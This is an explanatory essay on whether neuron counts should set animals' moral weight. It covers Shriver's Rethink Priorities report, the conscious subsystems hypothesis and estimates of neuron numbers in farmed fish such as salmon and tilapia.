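Shriver's report was part of a Rethink Priorities project on comparing welfare across species. Shriver assumes that moral weight depends on good and bad experiences, and considers the main ways that having more neurons might lead to more of these experiences.

One argument is that more neurons make an animal more intelligent, and that more intelligence gives it more moral weight. The first step is doubtful because how much a brain can process also depends on the number of connections, how fast signals travel, how soon a neuron can fire again and the distance between neurons, which gives small brains an advantage. The second is doubtful because we don't usually think that a child's pain matters less than an adult's, even though the child would score lower on an intelligence test. Intelligence might even make pain easier to bear, since a person at the dentist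 knows that the pain will soon be over and an animal may not.

Shriver takes more seriously the idea that a larger brain makes finer distinctions between good and bad. According to the philosopher Henry Shevlin, the extra distinctions might divide the same range of feeling into smaller steps, or they might extend the range, so that the worst pain gets worse. Only a wider range would clearly give a larger brain more moral weight. A thermometer with finer markings doesn't measure higher temperatures, and Shriver knows of no particular reason to think that brains are different.

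One argument is that more neurons produce more consciousness, or more intense pleasure and pain. This is best tested in humans, because they can say how much something hurts. One study found that people with a thicker cortex in an area that processes touch were more sensitive to heat and cold pain. In another, volunteers who underwent 20 minutes of painful stimulation a day for eight days gained grey matter in several regions. But studies of chronic pain most often find that regions associated with pain have shrunk.

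These studies measured tissue volume, not neuron counts. Adults grow few if any new neurons in the cortex, so most of the gain after eight days must have been something else. The studies therefore don't refute the scale claim, but they remove some evidence that people might cite for it.

Brain scans give a similar picture. Within one person, more pain generally goes with more activity in certain regions, but two people who both rate their pain eight out of ten can have very different scans. In 2013 Tor Wager and colleagues trained a computer program to tell from a scan whether someone was in physical pain, and it was right more than 90 per cent of the time. It relied on a pattern in which some regions became more active and others less, rather than on the total amount of activity.

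Brian Tomasik, who writes about animal suffering, has suggested that the intensity of a feeling might depend on the *proportion* of neurons involved. A small animal with most of its neurons responding to an injury could then suffer more than a large animal with a few per cent responding. This is speculative, but the human data that seem to support the scale claim would fit it equally well.

Shriver also imagines a network of eight neurons in which one direct connection is replaced with a chain of five more neurons, each of which always makes the next one fire. The network now has 13 neurons but still gives the same output for every input. If moral weight were proportional to neuron count, the network would now matter 62.5 per cent more, which Shriver finds implausible. A defender can reply that evolution tends to remove useless neurons, so extra neurons in real brains usually do something.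 The example is also less persuasive to people who aren't functionalists. Integrated information theory, for instance, allows two systems with the same inputs and outputs to differ in consciousness, though it would not simply count their neurons either.

Finally, every ability that matters to welfare needs some minimum number of neurons. To feel pain in a foot, an animal probably has to represent where the foot is, register how bad the injury is and connect this to what it does next. An animal with more neurons might therefore meet more of these minimums. Shriver accepts this but points to bees, which have fewer than a million neurons yet learn flexibly and appear to play. If the abilities are what matter, testing for them directly makes more sense than guessing from a neuron count.

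This reply works well for bees, which researchers have tested extensively, but less well for the many species that nobody has tested. Shriver also acknowledges that test results, such as evidence that a species can learn across a gap, don't tell us how many of its members equal one human.

Shriver concludes that neuron counts should not determine moral weight on their own but could be one input among several, along with evidence about particular abilities. Shriver also leaves room for the view that equal pains matter equally, whatever animal has them. One argument for that view is that feelings evolved to show how good or bad an animal's situation is compared with its alternatives, so a beetle's worst situation is as bad for the beetle as a human's worst situation is for the human.

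Averaging different measures of how much an animal feels can give different results depending on which animal we use as the unit. Suppose we think a chicken is equally likely to count for 1/390 of a human or the same as a human. If we take a human as the unit, the chicken's average weight is ½ × 1/390 + ½ × 1, or about half a human, which makes a human worth about two chickens. If we take a chicken as the unit, the human's average weight is ½ × 390 + ½ × 1, or about 195 chickens. Anyone who treats neuron counts as one input among several needs a reason to prefer one of these calculations.

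### The idea of hidden subjects

A larger brain might also have more moral weight because it contains more subjects, even if its experiences are no more intense. According to the conscious subsystems hypothesis, parts of a brain have experiences that the person never notices and can't report. The single-neuron theory is an extreme version of this hypothesis, but the proposed subjects are usually groups of neurons, each perhaps as large as an insect's brain. If so, a human in pain might contain hundreds or thousands of other subjects in pain.

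Bob Fischer, Shriver and Michael St. Jules set out the argument in two premises:

1. Some parts of a brain would be conscious if they operated alone.
2. A part that would be conscious alone is still conscious when it belongs to a larger conscious system.

A thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block gives the second premise some support. He imagined a billion people with radios, each doing the job of one brain cell, so that together they control a body as a brain would. Many functionalists would have to say that the whole system is conscious. The people in it would remain conscious too, so on this view one conscious thing can be made of others.

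The hypothesis need not be likely to affect decisions, because the number of hidden subjects could be huge. If there were one subject for every 220 million neurons, a chicken would have one and a human about 400. Suppose we give each premise a 20 per cent chance, and assume there is only one subject if either is false. The expected number in a human is then

0.2 × 0.2 × 400 + 0.96 × 1 ≈ 17

The number of possible subjects grows quickly as they get smaller. Some insects have about 10,000 neurons, and a human brain has enough for 8.6 million groups of that size. Even if we give each premise only a 5 per cent chance, and also give a 5 per cent chance to the idea that groups this small are conscious, we should expect about 1,076 subjects in a human brain.

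But a chicken's brain would have hidden subjects too. If we raise all three chances to 20 per cent, the expected numbers of subjects are about 68,800 for a human and 177 for a chicken, again a ratio of about 390. The hypothesis therefore gives about the same weights as counting neurons. Open Philanthropy, for which Muehlhauser wrote his report, once estimated that campaigns to improve the lives of farmed chickens do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the best health charities, if chickens count equally with humans. If a chicken counts 1/390 as much as a human, the campaigns still do about 26 times as much good per dollar.

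Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules think the hypothesis is very unlikely to be true, and they see two mistakes in the usual case for the first premise. One is that supporters apply theories such as the global workspace theory to small parts of the brain because those parts also broadcast information to other parts. The evidence for such theories comes from people who report their experiences, so it shows which brain processes go with consciousness in a whole person. It doesn't follow that the same process would be conscious in a fragment that reports nothing.

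The other mistake is to assume that a group of neurons in a human brain does what an insect brain with the same number of neurons does. A fruit fly's brain evolved to take in information from the senses, weigh the fly's needs and choose what to do. A piece of human cortex with as many neurons might only help to recognise faces. Functionalists hold that this difference is what matters, so they have little reason to expect thousands of fly-like minds in our heads. The extra neurons more plausibly let us perceive finer detail or distinguish more categories.

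The argument about function is strong against the claim that a brain contains thousands of subjects. It is weaker against the claim that a brain contains two, because the patients who stay conscious with half of their cortex disconnected make the first premise quite plausible for hemispheres. However, doubling the number of subjects would hardly change a ratio of 390.

Overlap also makes it hard to count the subjects in a brain. A brain missing any single neuron would still be conscious. If each of these nearly identical systems counts as a subject, one person contains billions of them. St. Jules would limit how far subjects can overlap, which keeps their number at most roughly proportional to the number of neurons. That limit is sensible, but it means the proportionality comes partly from the counting rule we chose.

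Acting on very small probabilities can also have unexpected implications. A person's body carries about two million mites, which together have perhaps 1 per cent as many neurons as the person's brain. If small groups of neurons can be conscious, the mites are more likely to be conscious too. Someone could also propose that animals with small brains feel pain most intensely because they can't dampen it. Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules argue that with so little evidence either way, we shouldn't allocate money based on such hypotheses.

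### How many neurons a farmed fish has

Even as one input among several, neuron counts need to be accurate, and the counts used for farmed fish are probably too low. Fabiano estimates that farmed fish have 50 million neurons, based on the brown ghost knifefish, which weighs about 10 grams. An online calculator that compares the harm done by different foods used only 10 million for salmon, a count taken from zebrafish, which weigh less than a gram. Both species are much smaller than a farmed salmon, which can weigh 3 kilograms.

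One estimate of the number of neurons in a salmon uses a curve relating body weight to neuron count in 131 species. The curve predicts 1.9 billion neurons, but most of the larger species used to make it are birds and mammals. Fish have brains about a fifteenth as heavy as those of birds and mammals of the same weight, and dividing by 15 gives about 130 million neurons. A human would then count as much as about 660 salmon, instead of 8,600 using the calculator's figure.

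Direct counts suggest that this is at least the right order of magnitude. Estienne, Simion and colleagues (2024), in *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes*, counted all the brain cells, not only neurons, in 11 species of fish. Brown trout with an average weight of 177 grams had about 101 million, and zebrafish had 9 million. If cell numbers kept rising with weight at the same rate, a 3-kilogram relative of the trout would have about 350 million brain cells. Half of those might be neurons, the share Fabiano assumes for fish whose neurons nobody has counted separately. But weight is an unreliable guide. One species of wrasse, a reef fish that breaks shells open against rocks, had nearly twice as many brain cells as the trout at about half the weight.

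The number of neurons can also vary widely within one species. *Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons* describes tilapia of the same age raised in identical tanks holding 15, 30, 60 or 120 fish, with as much food as they wanted. Fish from the less crowded tanks grew bigger and had more neurons. Among fish from the same tank, however, the bigger ones did not have more neurons, and bigger mice and chickens don't have more than smaller ones of their species either.

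A tilapia has no fixed number of neurons that we could use as its moral weight. If we weighted each fish by its own count, a fish from a crowded tank would matter less than its sibling from a roomier one, and a farm could reduce the measured suffering of its fish by packing them in more tightly. We don't weight people this way. Among the human brains that Goriely discusses, the highest neuron count is about 50% higher than the lowest, but nobody suggests that the person with the most neurons felt pain 50% more strongly.
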